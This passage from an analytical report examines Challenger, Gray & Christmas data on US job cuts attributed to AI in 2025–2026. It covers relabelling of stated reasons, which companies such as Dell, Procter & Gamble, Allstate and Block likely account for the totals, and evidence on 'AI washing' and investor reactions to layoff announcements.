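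The combined count could also understate the growth, because it includes any 2025 job cuts attributed to technological updates that did not involve AI. Excluding any such cuts would lower the starting figure and make the increase larger than 3.7-fold.

### Cuts that might have come from other categories

Employers could also have started citing AI where they previously gave a vaguer reason or none. The next table shows average monthly cuts for the main reasons, calculated from the firm's totals for 2025 and for January to August 2026.

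| Stated reason | Monthly average, 2025 | Monthly average, January–August 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Intelligence | 4,570 | 14,522 | +218% |
| Technological Update (both rows) | 1,685 | 171 | −90% |
| No Reason Provided | 1,827 | 239 | −87% |
| Market/Economic Conditions | 21,101 | 13,167 | −38% |
| Cost-Cutting | 6,783 | 4,484 | −34% |
| Closing | 15,957 | 11,422 | −28% |
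| Restructuring | 11,134 | 9,206 | −17% |
| All reasons except AI and DOGE Actions | 71,482 | 51,717 | −28% |

Announced cuts fell for every reason in the table except AI, so a fall in one category is not by itself a sign of relabelling. If employers had relabelled many of a category's cuts as AI, that category should have fallen by clearly more than the 28 percent fall for all non-AI reasons combined.

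"No Reason Provided" fell by much more. If it had declined by 28 percent, it would have had about 1,320 cuts a month in 2026, but it had 239. The gap of about 1,080 a month equals 11 percent of the rise in AI cuts. The same calculation for technological updates also gives about 11 percent. Together the two gaps equal roughly a fifth of AI's growth, which is the basis for the estimate at the start of this section. The estimate is rough because these categories might not otherwise have declined in step with the rest. Some employers that used to give no reason may also now be citing tariffs or lost contracts.

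"Restructuring", a much larger category and the one many people would first suspect of being relabelled as AI, fell by less than most other reasons. This is partly because employers cited it for 16,173 cuts in August 2026. Without August, its monthly average was down 26 percent from 2025, close to the figure for all other reasons. Leaving out the busy end of 2025 makes little difference to the comparison. Figures in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* give a monthly average of 11,161 restructuring cuts for January to September 2025, almost the same as for the full year.

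Job cuts attributed to "Cost-Cutting" fell slightly more than job cuts overall, but only because they had spiked in October 2025. In the other eleven months of 2025 they averaged about 2,800 a month, less than in 2026.

The stable restructuring total is some evidence against a large shift of cuts from restructuring to AI, but it doesn't rule one out, because new restructuring cuts could replace the relabelled ones. Suppose that in 2026 employers attributed to AI 20,000 cuts they would once have called restructuring, while new mergers and reorganizations added 20,000 cuts to restructuring. The restructuring total would not change.

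Another way to look for hidden relabelling is to compare the AI count with total job cuts in the technology industry. In August 2026, Andy Challenger said that AI-related cuts had been "limited outside of the Tech sector". From January to July 2026, the AI count for all industries was 102,338 higher than in the same months of 2025, but technology companies' total announced cuts were only 59,772 higher, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. If all the AI cuts in both years had been in technology, the industry's cuts for other reasons would have fallen by 42,566, from 78,876 to 36,310.

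Relabelling within technology companies could explain that fall. A company that would have blamed over-hiring or slow demand in 2025 may have blamed AI in 2026. In that case, relabelling would account for as much as 42 percent of the rise in AI cuts, about twice the estimate from the table of reasons. Andy Challenger has also said that employers' messaging about AI swung "from hedging to aggressively citing it".

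The true figure is probably lower than 42 percent. Some AI cuts, such as Visa's, came from outside technology, and each one in 2026 reduces the amount of relabelling needed to explain the technology industry's numbers. Cuts for other reasons also fell by about a third across the private and nonprofit sectors over the same period, so technology companies would likely have announced fewer of them even without relabelling.

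## Which employers make up the AI total, and what did they say?

Procter & Gamble, Dell, Allstate, Dow and Block probably account for a little over a quarter of the job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. Challenger doesn't publish how many cuts it counted at each employer, so this estimate is inferred by comparing companies' announcements with the firm's monthly totals by reason, industry and state. The employers behind the AI cuts in April and May, which made up 42 percent of the year's total, are mostly unknown.

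### Matching the large months to companies

| Month | AI-attributed cuts | Likely main source | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 31,039 | Amazon | 33,281 cuts in technology; 40,108 in Washington State |
| January 2026 | 7,624 | Dow | 4,701 cuts in chemicals, where AI was the main reason |
| February 2026 | 4,680 | Block | Block cited AI for more than 4,000 cuts |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | Dell | Dell made up most of the 18,720 cuts in technology |
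| April 2026 | 21,490 | Unknown | 33,361 cuts in technology |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | Unknown | 38,242 cuts in technology; 5,731 in FinTech |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | Procter & Gamble, Allstate | 16,807 cuts in consumer products; 5,711 in insurance |

Amazon is the best candidate for October 2025 because it announced a large round of corporate layoffs that month and has its headquarters in Washington State. Challenger, Gray & Christmas also treats it as a technology company. Amazon's seasonal jobs made up 250,000 of the 250,466 technology hires the firm recorded that month.

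The month's other very large entry was in warehousing, where cuts rose from 984 in September to 47,878. Georgia had 46,710 cuts, so most of the warehousing cuts probably came from one company based there. The only reason with enough cuts to include them was "Cost-Cutting", with 50,437. Few of the cuts under that reason could then have come from technology companies, which makes it more likely that Challenger filed Amazon's cuts under AI. Challenger could still have filed some of them under "Market/Economic Conditions", which had 21,104.

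Challenger almost certainly counted Amazon's next round of layoffs under a reason other than AI. According to CBS News' *Layoffs jumped in January as companies pull back on hiring* (2026), the company announced 16,000 cuts in January 2026, more than twice that month's AI total. If Amazon was behind the October figure, Challenger filed two rounds of layoffs at the same company, three months apart, under different reasons. Dow, the chemical manufacturer, and Pinterest, the image-sharing site, both partly blamed AI for their layoffs in January. Chemical companies announced 4,701 cuts that month and only 274 more by the end of April, and Andy Challenger told Blumenfeld that AI was the main reason they had given. Dow therefore probably supplied more than half of January's AI cuts.

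The match for February is closer. Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, taking it from over 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. Fortune (2026) reported that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, tied the cuts directly to AI. Those 4,000 jobs equal 85 percent of the month's AI total.

Blumenfeld did not name any employer that cited AI in April or May. HR Dive (2026), a trade publication for human resources managers, mentioned Microsoft and Meta in its coverage of the April figures, but only as companies investing heavily in AI. 中财网 listed Snap, which owns Snapchat, and Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, among the technology companies that blamed AI for large layoffs in 2026. It gave no dates or numbers for these layoffs, so they can't be matched to a month.

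In May, employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI and technology companies announced 38,242 cuts, but these were not all the same jobs. Financial technology (FinTech) companies, which Challenger counts as a separate industry, attributed most of their 5,731 cuts to AI. At least 2,500 of the technology cuts must therefore have had another stated reason.

### Dell and the March total

AI began its five-month run as the leading reason for job cuts in March 2026, and that may have depended on how Challenger classified the cuts at Dell, the computer maker. Blumenfeld said technology's 18,720 cuts came mainly from a workforce reduction Dell had disclosed in its annual filing. Dell had 97,000 employees on January 30, 2026, down from 108,000 a year earlier, according to CFO Dive (2026). That drop of 11,000 equals 59 percent of the technology total.

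In the passage of the filing that CFO Dive quoted, Dell attributed the smaller workforce to "disciplined cost management", including reorganizations and limits on external hiring. It also referred to aligning its investments with its strategic priorities, which could include AI, since Dell sells AI servers. But the passage does not mention AI, and a reader who had only this passage would probably classify the cuts as "Cost-Cutting" or "Restructuring".

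Challenger probably filed Dell's cuts under AI. The four largest reasons in March appear to have been AI (15,341 cuts), closings (13,931), restructuring (8,726) and market conditions (6,597). If Dell accounted for more than half of the technology total, its entry was larger than 9,360. Unless Challenger split that entry, only AI and closings were large enough to include it, and the quoted passage doesn't mention closing a site.

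The industry totals also suggest that the AI count included Dell's 11,000 cuts. Other technology companies announced only 7,720 cuts in March, so if Dell's were not in the AI count, at least 7,621 of the month's AI cuts must have come from other industries. That is possible, but it would be surprising at a time when Andy Challenger described technology as the main industry citing AI.

Challenger may have relied on something else Dell said, in the filing or elsewhere. If it relied only on the quoted passage, it attributed to AI about 11,000 cuts that Dell had not explained that way. Counting them under another reason would leave AI with about 4,300 cuts in March, behind closings, restructuring and market conditions, and would lower the AI total for January to November by 8 percent.

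Dell's case also differs from an ordinary announcement because the 11,000 jobs had already disappeared, between early 2025 and January 2026. Challenger seems to have counted them all in March 2026, when Dell reported its new headcount. Some were probably jobs that Dell left unfilled after people quit, and some were probably outside the United States, since the headcount is worldwide.

### Four kinds of statement about AI

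Employers who cite AI generally mean that it already does the work, that they expect it to do the work later, that they are moving money from payroll to AI, or that they are reorganizing their staff around AI tools.

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said in an August 2025 podcast interview that AI agents were already talking to customers and that the company had cut its customer service staff from 9,000 to roughly 5,000 as a result, according to CIO Dive (2025). His statement is more specific than most about AI because he gave the task, the system and the staff numbers before and after. The reduction doesn't establish that 4,000 people lost their jobs, since some may have moved to other departments.

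It is also unclear whether Challenger counted the Salesforce cuts. The firm recorded no AI cuts in August 2025 and 7,000 in September, so Salesforce could account for more than half of the September figure. Technology companies announced 5,639 cuts for all reasons that month, so at least 1,361 of the AI cuts came from other industries.

Procter & Gamble plans to automate much of its manufacturing and logistics by 2030 and to cut the jobs as the systems arrive. Visa made a similar but less specific statement that AI would reshape work. Such forecasts can be sincere but wrong, because the companies are cutting jobs based on what they think the technology will be able to do.

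In March 2026, Blumenfeld reported that Meta was laying off staff in Reality Labs, its virtual and augmented reality division, as it shifted its focus to AI. On that account, Meta cut the jobs to free up money for AI, not because an AI system had learned to do them. This was Challenger's description rather than a statement from Meta. Dropbox had been more explicit about making room for AI specialists.

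Andy Challenger thinks companies across the technology industry are moving money from jobs to AI. In March he said that "companies are shifting budgets toward AI investments at the expense of jobs". In April he added that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is" being replaced, evidently meaning that companies are now spending it on AI. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) similarly reported that some technology firms say they are moving spending from labor to AI. Andrew Stettner of the National Employment Law Project, a nonprofit, told CBS News that he didn't think companies were laying people off "because they know AI can replace workers", though he did think they were investing in it.

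If this is right, the AI count could rise quickly without AI becoming better at anyone's job. A company that needs a billion dollars for data centers might cut its recruiting staff, its sales staff or a failing product, and it could accurately cite AI as the reason. The cuts would depend on how much companies want to spend on AI and how easily they can raise the money in other ways. Andy Challenger did say that AI was replacing some roles in technology companies, where it can write code. In other industries, he said, AI "can't replace jobs completely" but is still causing job losses.

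Block presented its cuts as a reorganization around AI. According to Axios' *Mass layoffs* (2026), Dorsey wrote that the company's "intelligence tools", together with "smaller and flatter teams", had made a new way of working possible. Block already used these tools, so his statement is partly similar to Salesforce's, but he did not claim that AI had taken over 4,000 particular jobs. Flatter teams need fewer managers with or without AI, and Dorsey did not separate the two effects.

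Dorsey also predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year (Angelo, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*). Others doubted his explanation even for Block. Bloomberg's *Dorsey's 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) described deep cynicism about companies that present ordinary cost-cutting as technological progress.

The four kinds overlap, and some cuts in the AI category fit none of them. Chegg lost customers to AI products and so needed fewer staff. Challenger could still make its count much more informative by recording which kind of statement each employer made. Readers could then look mostly at cases like Salesforce's to see how many jobs AI can already do, and add cases like Meta's to study the effects of the AI investment boom.

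### Technology and other industries

Technology companies announced 178,450 job cuts from January to November 2026, according to Blumenfeld. That was 26 percent of all announced cuts and more than three times as many as in any other industry. In May, Andy Challenger called technology the primary industry citing AI.

Challenger's reports have no table of reasons by industry, but the monthly totals limit how many of the AI cuts could have come from technology companies. In November, employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts, while technology companies announced only 6,949 for any reason, so at least 14,043 of the AI cuts came from other industries. Adding the chemical cuts from January and just over half of the FinTech cuts from May brings this to about 21,600, or 15 percent of the year's AI total, so technology's share is probably no higher than 85 percent.

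By the same arithmetic, employers must have given reasons other than AI for about 58,000 of the technology cuts, or roughly a third. Andy Challenger has named several such reasons. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), he blamed the industry's 154,445 cuts in 2025 on AI "coupled with over-hiring over the last decade". In February 2026 he told Blumenfeld that technology companies also faced regulatory concerns, a slowdown in digital advertising, and higher costs for workers and funding.

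FinTech is a much smaller industry, but its cuts grew faster. They reached 15,034 by the end of November, up 254 percent from the same months of 2025, and more than a third of them came in May. These figures apparently exclude Block, a payments company that would have made them larger, since Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) lists only 110 FinTech cuts for February. The firm probably counted Block under technology, and CFO Dive (2026) also described it as one of the technology companies behind the increase in cuts early in the year.

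Transportation, with 41,748 cuts, and health care, with 34,426, had the most cuts after technology through the end of July, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026). Neither contributed much to the AI total. Most of the transportation cuts came from the delivery company UPS, which announced in January that it would cut 30,000 jobs. Challenger seems to have filed these under "Contract Loss", which totaled 31,416 cuts by the end of February.

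Through July 2026, the only health care job cuts attributed to AI in the reports were the 39 telehealth jobs from October 2025. Hospitals and health companies may have cut few jobs because of AI, but they may also have been slower to give it as a reason. In the dispute over the Montefiore nurses, for example, the hospital resisted that explanation.

### Procter & Gamble

Andy Challenger told Human Resources Director that the companies citing AI in November 2026 were "consumer product makers and insurers, not just technology companies". This was less of a change than he suggested, because Dow, a chemical maker, was already part of the January total. But the November numbers were much larger, and probably came almost entirely from two companies.

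Luc Reynaert, Procter & Gamble's chief product supply officer, presented the plan to shrink its product-supply workforce, including contractors, by 20 to 30 percent at an investor event on November 19. P&G didn't give a number of jobs, but it had earlier said that 52,000 people in 35 countries worked for it in the affected areas, according to trend's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026), an Austrian news report. That would make the target 10,400 to 15,600 jobs, not counting contractors. Sellers (2026), in *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk*, estimated 10,000 to 15,000 from the share of P&G's 104,000 employees who work in manufacturing.

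Challenger's tables suggest that it recorded a number for P&G toward the upper end of the range. Cuts in Ohio, P&G's home state, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 in November 2026. If other Ohio employers cut as many jobs as they had the previous November, P&G's entry was about 14,400. Cuts in the consumer products industry rose from 2,304 to 16,807, and the same calculation gives about 14,500. Both estimates are close to 28 percent of 52,000. They are rough because other employers' cuts vary from year to year, but an entry at the bottom of the range would require unusually large cuts by other employers in both Ohio and consumer products.

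An entry of this size would mean that Challenger applied the percentage to P&G's worldwide workforce. The November total is supposed to measure cuts announced by US-based employers, including P&G, but many of the people who lose their jobs may work in other countries. In that case, anyone comparing the AI count with American employment would be including foreign jobs in only the first figure.

Challenger probably attributed almost all of the cuts it recorded for P&G to AI. Even if every technology and insurance cut in November had been attributed to AI, another 8,332 AI cuts would have had to come from other industries, and P&G's plan is the only known announcement large enough to account for them. *Human Resources Director* also reported that P&G had named AI among its reasons.

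But the company mostly talked about automation. Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026), a Dow Jones story about the event, quotes Reynaert on automation and the skills it requires, and doesn't mention AI. The plan is part of Supply 3.0, a program P&G has been running for several years to digitize and automate its supply chain. P&G described the result as an "intelligent, self-orchestrating" network that will sense demand as it changes, which could well involve AI. According to Sellers, P&G's chief executive, Shailesh Jejurikar, also told investors that the company was increasingly using AI to speed up its processes.

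Challenger has had a separate category for automation since the start of 2026, and P&G's plan would have fit there at least as well. Counting it there would have reduced November's AI total from 20,992 to about 6,600. That would still have been well above the previous three months, but few people would have described it as AI's return "in a big way", as Andy Challenger did.

Costs are another part of the explanation. P&G wants to save up to $10 billion from mid-2026 to mid-2030 and expects higher commodity prices to cost it about $1.4 billion after tax in its current financial year. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at the investment firm Annex Wealth Management, questioned how much of the $10 billion would come from new efficiencies and how much would merely offset higher energy and freight costs. Sellers concluded that automation and cost pressure both appeared to play a part, which seems right.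 Cheaper materials might have made the company less eager to automate, but it couldn't run its plants with a quarter fewer people without automating some of the work.

### Allstate

Allstate, the insurer based in Northbrook, Illinois, cited AI as a factor in its job cuts, according to Human Resources Director. Challenger hasn't published a number for the company, but its tables allow an estimate like the one for P&G. Insurance cuts rose from 649 in November 2025 to 5,711 in November 2026, an increase of 5,062. Cuts in Illinois rose by 5,102. An announcement of about 5,100 job cuts at Allstate would explain both increases, although other large insurers, including State Farm, are also based in the state.

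If P&G accounted for about 14,400 cuts, these two companies would make up 93 percent of the AI total for November. All other employers, including technology companies, would have cited AI for only about 1,500 cuts. The apparent spread of AI layoffs to new industries would then reflect just one employer in each of two industries.

Allstate has a stronger claim than P&G that AI already does some of the work. Its chief executive, Thomas Wilson, said on its third-quarter earnings call that the company had expanded its AI assistant, ALLIE, to handle millions of service calls and planned to add capabilities in early 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls* (2026). In the quoted remarks, Wilson did not connect those calls to job cuts. Allstate's call center staff may be among those losing their jobs, but ALLIE could also be taking calls that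 would otherwise have meant longer waits.

### From announcements to outcomes

The outcome of these announcements will be easier to check for some companies than for others. Salesforce and Dell reported reductions that had already happened, so neither can cancel them, although either could hire again. Block gave a target of just under 6,000 employees, which readers can check against its next annual report.

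If P&G's manufacturing workforce shrinks by 20 to 30 percent by the company's 2030 deadline, it will fall from about 51,000 people to between 36,000 and 41,000. P&G reports its total headcount and the share in manufacturing every year, so outsiders can follow its progress, except for contractors, whom it doesn't count as employees. The company may not need to lay off many people, because it could reach its target over four years by leaving jobs empty if 5 to 9 percent of these workers quit or retired each year.

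New hiring can also offset some of the cuts. In May 2026, technology companies announced 38,242 job cuts but also planned to hire 11,250 people, more than any other industry. Some may have been replacing the staff they let go with people who had different skills, as Dropbox did. Challenger reports cuts and hiring plans in separate tables that don't connect a company's new jobs with the ones it eliminated.

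Amazon announced 16,000 more job cuts in January, three months after its October layoffs. The National Eating Disorder Association, by contrast, withdrew its chatbot, though it may not have rehired the helpline's staff.

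## Do employers have reasons to overstate or hide AI's role?

Employers have reasons both to overstate and to hide AI's role. A company that blames AI for job cuts may look modern to investors rather than badly run, but it may also frighten its remaining staff and attract bad press. Good evidence shows that companies manage what they say about layoffs, but the evidence that investors reward them for blaming AI is much weaker. Nobody seems to have measured how many AI-attributed cuts had little to do with AI, or how many cuts AI caused that employers explained in some other way.

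### The case for overstatement

AI washing means attributing job cuts to AI when they were made for other reasons. People who argue that it is common assume that investors like to hear that a company is using AI, that they dislike hearing that it hired too many people or that demand is weak, and that outsiders can't check which explanation is true. If so, a company that had to cut jobs anyway would gain by blaming AI, with little risk of being proved wrong.

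In January 2026, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics concluded in *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026) that companies did not appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*, the firm also suspected that some companies were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" to avoid admitting problems such as past over-hiring. Some press coverage went further. ITPro wrote that companies "aren't laying off workers because of AI", a claim about all companies, although Oxford Economics had only voiced a suspicion about some.

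Oxford supported its conclusion with Challenger's data. In the first eleven months of 2025, employers cited AI for nearly 55,000 cuts and market and economic conditions for 245,000. Between 1.5 and 1.8 million American workers lose their jobs in a typical month, so the AI cuts were small by either measure. The comparison with market conditions is now out of date, because employers attributed more cuts to AI than to market conditions in the first seven months of 2026. Even in 2025, the figures showed that employers rarely blamed AI, but did not show that those who did were wrong. If blaming AI were as attractive as the argument assumes, more employers might have done it.

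Oxford also proposed a test based on productivity. If AI were replacing workers at scale, output per worker should be growing faster. Oxford found that it generally wasn't, though it added that this could change quickly. The test is reasonable for claims of mass replacement, but it can't show whether the employers in Challenger's count were honest. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so if AI had taken over all the work of 55,000 of them, output per worker would have risen by about 0.03 percent, too little to notice in national statistics.

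Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Lichtenberg that headlines often attribute job cuts to AI, but that the wording of the announcements is something like "We expect that AI will cover this work." In his view, these companies are "just hoping", and they say it because they think investors want to hear it. Visa and Procter & Gamble fit his description of the wording, since both described future changes, but his explanation of the motive is a guess. A chief executive could also cut jobs in the sincere but mistaken belief that AI will soon do the work.

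*Companies are increasingly AI washing*, in The Week, quotes JP Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, on this kind of mistake. He says that chief executives who know little about AI lay off 20 to 30 percent of their employees and plan to "backfill them with AI". Forrester thinks many of these companies have no mature AI system ready for the work, and it predicts that they will quietly reverse more than half of the layoffs they attributed to AI. The payments company Klarna has already done something similar. Its chief executive had promoted AI as a replacement for human workers, but in May 2025 he ended an AI-driven hiring freeze and began adding staff so that customers could always reach a person. A reversal like this shows that the company expected too much of AI, but it doesn't show that AI was a pretext. If anything, a company that stopped hiring because it trusted AI gave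 its real reason.

### Do investors reward layoffs blamed on AI?

Economists usually measure investors' reactions with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the stock market, then measure how far the price departed from that pattern in the days around an announcement. No published event study seems to isolate layoffs that employers attributed to AI, so the evidence comes from studies of older layoffs, broader groups of recent layoffs, and other AI announcements.

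The largest of the older studies gives little support to the idea that investors welcome layoffs in general. *The Changing Relationship Between Job Loss Announcements and Stock Prices* (Farber and Hallock, 2008) covers 4,273 announcements by large American companies, collected from the Wall Street Journal for 1970 to 1999. The companies' shares fell by an average of 0.3 percent relative to the market over the three days around an announcement. The average fall was 0.6 percent in the 1970s and 0.2 percent in the 1980s, and by the 1990s it was too small to distinguish from zero.

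The same study does support the premise that admitting to weak demand is costly, since share prices fell more when companies blamed a slump in demand than when they gave other reasons. *Layoff announcements and employment guarantee announcements*, a study of 154 firms that announced layoffs in 1993 and 1994, found a similar gap between "reactive" and "proactive" reasons. Neither study shows that the wording itself caused the larger falls. Companies that blame weak demand usually do have weak demand, and investors may be reacting to that.

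Goldman Sachs analysts found that, in more recent layoffs, giving a benign reason no longer helped companies' share prices much. According to *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025), most of the increase in layoff announcements came from public companies that gave such reasons, including restructuring driven by automation, but their shares still fell by an average of 2 percent. The analysts suggested that investors didn't believe the companies. Compared with others in their industries, these companies had faster growth in capital spending, debt and interest costs, and slower growth in profits, so they may have been cutting jobs to pay their bills.

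Those figures also fit companies that really are cutting staff to help pay for AI. Their capital spending, debt and interest costs would be rising too, and investors could believe the explanation but still dislike the plan.

A fall in the share price doesn't prove that blaming AI was a bad choice either, because the company had to give some explanation and a different one might have led to a larger fall. If its shares would have fallen by 4 percent after it admitted to weak sales, a fall of 2 percent after it blamed automation was a good result. Goldman's average can't show whether blaming AI helped, because nobody observes how the same company's shares would have moved after a different announcement.

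According to the financial newsletter Briefs, CNBC tracked 23 S&P 500 companies that had explicitly tied layoffs to AI. By May 15, 2026, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, by about 25 percent on average. This is weak evidence that the announcements hurt share prices. If each company's shares had an even chance of falling, 13 or more of the 23 would have fallen about a third of the time. The 25 percent average leaves out the ten companies whose shares did not fall, and the tally apparently makes no adjustment for the rest of the market. The price changes also reflect many months of unrelated news. Nike's shares were down about 35 percent since January, when it cut nearly 800 distribution jobs and cited automation, but a cut that small for a company of Nike's size can hardly explain the drop.

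The best evidence that investors reward talk about AI comes from research that isn't about layoffs. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) is about companies that exaggerate their investments in AI. Li compared what managers at 721 American companies said about AI on earnings calls from 2016 to 2024 with the AI specialists those companies employed, according to résumé data. When a company talked more about AI, it did not go on to hire more AI staff, but the talk did raise its share price for a few days. In a poster on the study, Li put the gain at 0.2 percent for a one-standard-deviation increase in AI talk, and found that it turned into a loss within a year. Companies that were about to sell new shares talked much more about AI, and investors then rewarded the talk about seven times as much.

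This supports two of the premises behind AI washing. Investors respond to an AI story at first, and they take months to find out whether it is true. The effect is small, though, and Li's sample excludes technology companies, which announce most of the job cuts attributed to AI. Hiring AI specialists is also a poor measure of whether AI has replaced anyone, because a company can replace its customer service staff with software it buys.

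CBS News reported that shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose by about 600 percent after it announced plans to move from footwear to AI. Few executives will expect a layoff announcement to have a similar effect, but the example may help explain why many of them believe investors want to hear about AI. That belief can motivate AI washing even if it is wrong.

Companies that sell AI have a further reason to attribute layoffs to it. Salesforce credited its own Agentforce software with replacing some of its support engineers, a claim that also advertises Agentforce to other businesses. That motive is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false, and Salesforce gave more evidence than most companies did.

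### What managers say about their own explanations

The most direct evidence of AI washing is a December 2025 survey of 1,000 American hiring managers by Resume.org, a résumé website. HR Dive reported that 59 percent said their companies presented layoffs or hiring slowdowns as driven by AI because "it plays better with stakeholders" than citing financial constraints. Only 17 percent said this described their company exactly, while 42 percent said it did somewhat.

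The 59 percent is a share of the managers surveyed, though it is often repeated as though 59 percent of AI layoffs were fake. The question covered hiring slowdowns as well as layoffs, and only 55 percent of the companies expected any layoffs in 2026. It also combined a practice with a motive, so a manager whose company talks up AI for some other reason had no answer that fit. Hiring managers don't necessarily write layoff announcements or know why someone else worded them as they did. The sponsor also has an interest in a striking result, because surveys like this bring it publicity.

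In the same survey, about 45 percent of the managers said that AI had had little or no effect on staffing at their companies. Since 59 and 45 add up to 104, at least 4 percent of the companies must have played up AI even though it had barely affected their staffing, and the share could be as high as 45 percent. The survey is therefore consistent with nearly all the companies that played up AI exaggerating a real effect, or with most of them claiming an effect that was small or nonexistent.

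Despite these problems, the survey makes it hard to believe that AI washing is rare. More than half of these managers admitted to at least a mild form of it, and people tend to understate behavior that makes their employer look dishonest.

There is also older evidence that companies plan layoff announcements with investors in mind. Julian Kolev of Southern Methodist University and a co-author studied Fortune 500 companies from 1970 to 2010. According to the university's business school, they found that companies were more likely to announce layoffs in the days after bad economic news, such as layoffs at a very large company, when the announcement would hurt their own share price less. Companies that time their announcements this carefully probably also think about what reason to give.

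### Announced layoffs that never happen

Cappelli also told Lichtenberg about research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced to raise their share price but never carried out. He said this worked until "a few decades ago", when investors noticed and prices stopped rising. He didn't name the research, and his account is hard to reconcile with Farber and Hallock, who found that share prices fell on average after layoff announcements in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the reaction became less negative over time. Some companies may still have profited from phantom layoffs, but investors did not generally reward layoff announcements in those decades.

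There is better evidence that a layoff announcement doesn't settle what happens next. In *Shareholder Value and Workforce Downsizing, 1981-2006*, Jung (2012) compared the layoff plans of more than 700 large American corporations with what they later did, and found that investors, managers and workers continued to fight over the cuts after companies announced them.

Phantom layoffs, which are announced but never carried out, would also inflate Challenger's AI count, even if the employer was sincere in citing AI. They differ from AI washing, in which people do lose their jobs but the stated reason is false. Phantom layoffs could be a serious problem with plans like Procter & Gamble's, which leaves the company about four years to change its mind.

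### Reasons to keep quiet about AI

*Managing the “Downside” of Downsizing* (2023) cites several reviews of research showing that layoffs draw negative reactions from employees. Blaming AI could make those reactions worse. Employees who remain after cuts due to weak sales can hope that sales will recover, but if the cuts were due to AI, they have reason to think that the software will improve and threaten their jobs too.

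Attributing job cuts to AI may lower an employer's productivity. In a Fortune article (2026), one of a group of researchers described their analysis of millions of job satisfaction reviews and hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements by American public companies over five years. They found that AI-linked job cuts made employees feel worse about AI, and that employees' feelings about AI were among the strongest predictors of how productive a company was when using it. The researchers concluded that cutting jobs in the name of AI defeats its own purpose. If they are right, employers that really are replacing workers with AI, and need the remaining workers to cooperate in using it, have the most to lose by admitting the replacement.

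Employers may also hide AI's role to avoid publicity. Andy Challenger said in July 2025 that he suspected employers of describing some AI cuts as technological updates. Some companies "don't want press on it", he said, according to HR Dive. UPS may have had the same worry in 2024, when it played down its chief executive's remarks linking layoffs to AI.

Labor agreements can give an employer a more concrete reason to hide AI's role. At Montefiore, admitting that AI had replaced the nurses would have obliged the hospital to meet with union leaders. The hospital objected to the union's account, perhaps rightly, but it would have had reason to object even if AI had replaced the nurses, so its objection is weak evidence of what happened.

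Competition might also encourage secrecy. Ju's *Caught up in the AI rat race* discusses "AI hushing", in which companies understate their AI investments to avoid giving rivals useful information. The paper is about investment, but the same logic could apply to layoffs. If an insurer announces that AI now handles a certain kind of claim, other insurers learn that this is possible.

Employers that keep quiet about AI's role are harder to count than those that exaggerate it. For its *2026 AI Layoffs Report* (2026), Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé software, surveyed 1,000 Americans who had lost jobs to downsizing, restructuring or budget cuts in the previous two years. Of these, 22 percent said their employer had told them directly that automation had replaced their role. Another 31 percent suspected AI had played a part but had no confirmation, and 47 percent did not believe it had.

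The 31 percent figure does not measure concealed AI layoffs, since workers may suspect AI because they read about it in the news. Suspicion was most common among the youngest workers. Employers most often cited cost-cutting (37 percent) and restructuring (31 percent). Either could be the whole truth, and explanations this vague could equally cover AI, a lost customer or a bad quarter.

The 22 percent figure is more informative, although "automation" covers more than AI. These employers told the workers but may not have told anyone else. Challenger relies mostly on public information, so it could count a company's cuts under "Restructuring" even if the company was honest with the people it dismissed.

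### Why the two biases need not cancel

The count of job cuts attributed to AI leaves out cuts that AI caused but employers explained in some other way, and it includes cuts that employers wrongly blamed on AI. The first error lowers the count and the second raises it, but they need not be equal. Even if they were, the correct total could hide which workers AI was replacing. This would happen if, for example, hospitals and banks gave other reasons for 20,000 cuts that AI caused, while technology companies wrongly blamed AI for 20,000 others.

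A steady bias would at least leave the trend intact. If the AI count were always half the true number, it would still double whenever the true number doubled. The trend goes wrong when employers' habits change, as in this invented example:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cuts AI really caused | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Of these, explained in some other way | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Other cuts wrongly blamed on AI | 5,000 | 35,000 |
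| Recorded under AI | 25,000 | 75,000 |

The count triples even though AI eliminates the same number of jobs in both years. Within each year, the cuts that employers wrongly attribute to AI partly offset the ones where they hide its role. But when mentioning AI becomes more attractive, employers who used to hide its role start to admit it, and others start to blame AI for cuts they made for other reasons, so both changes raise the count.

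In the July 2026 report by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, Andy Challenger said that naming AI could win over investors but drive away current and prospective employees, and that "that's why" companies had gone from hedging to citing AI aggressively. This explanation is incomplete because it gives companies one reason to cite AI and one reason not to. Companies would change their message only if investors had come to matter more to them, or employees less. Slower hiring might have made employees matter less, since a company that isn't recruiting has less reason to worry about putting off applicants.

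By December 2025, executives at Amazon, Target and JPMorgan Chase were talking openly about needing fewer people because of AI, and Clifford quoted a colleague's remark that a smaller workforce was becoming "a badge of honor" among the heads of Fortune 500 companies. These examples don't establish how much of the increase in the AI count came from this change in tone. The rough estimate from Challenger's tables attributes about a fifth of the recent rise to relabelling, but it includes both employers who became more honest and employers who became less honest.

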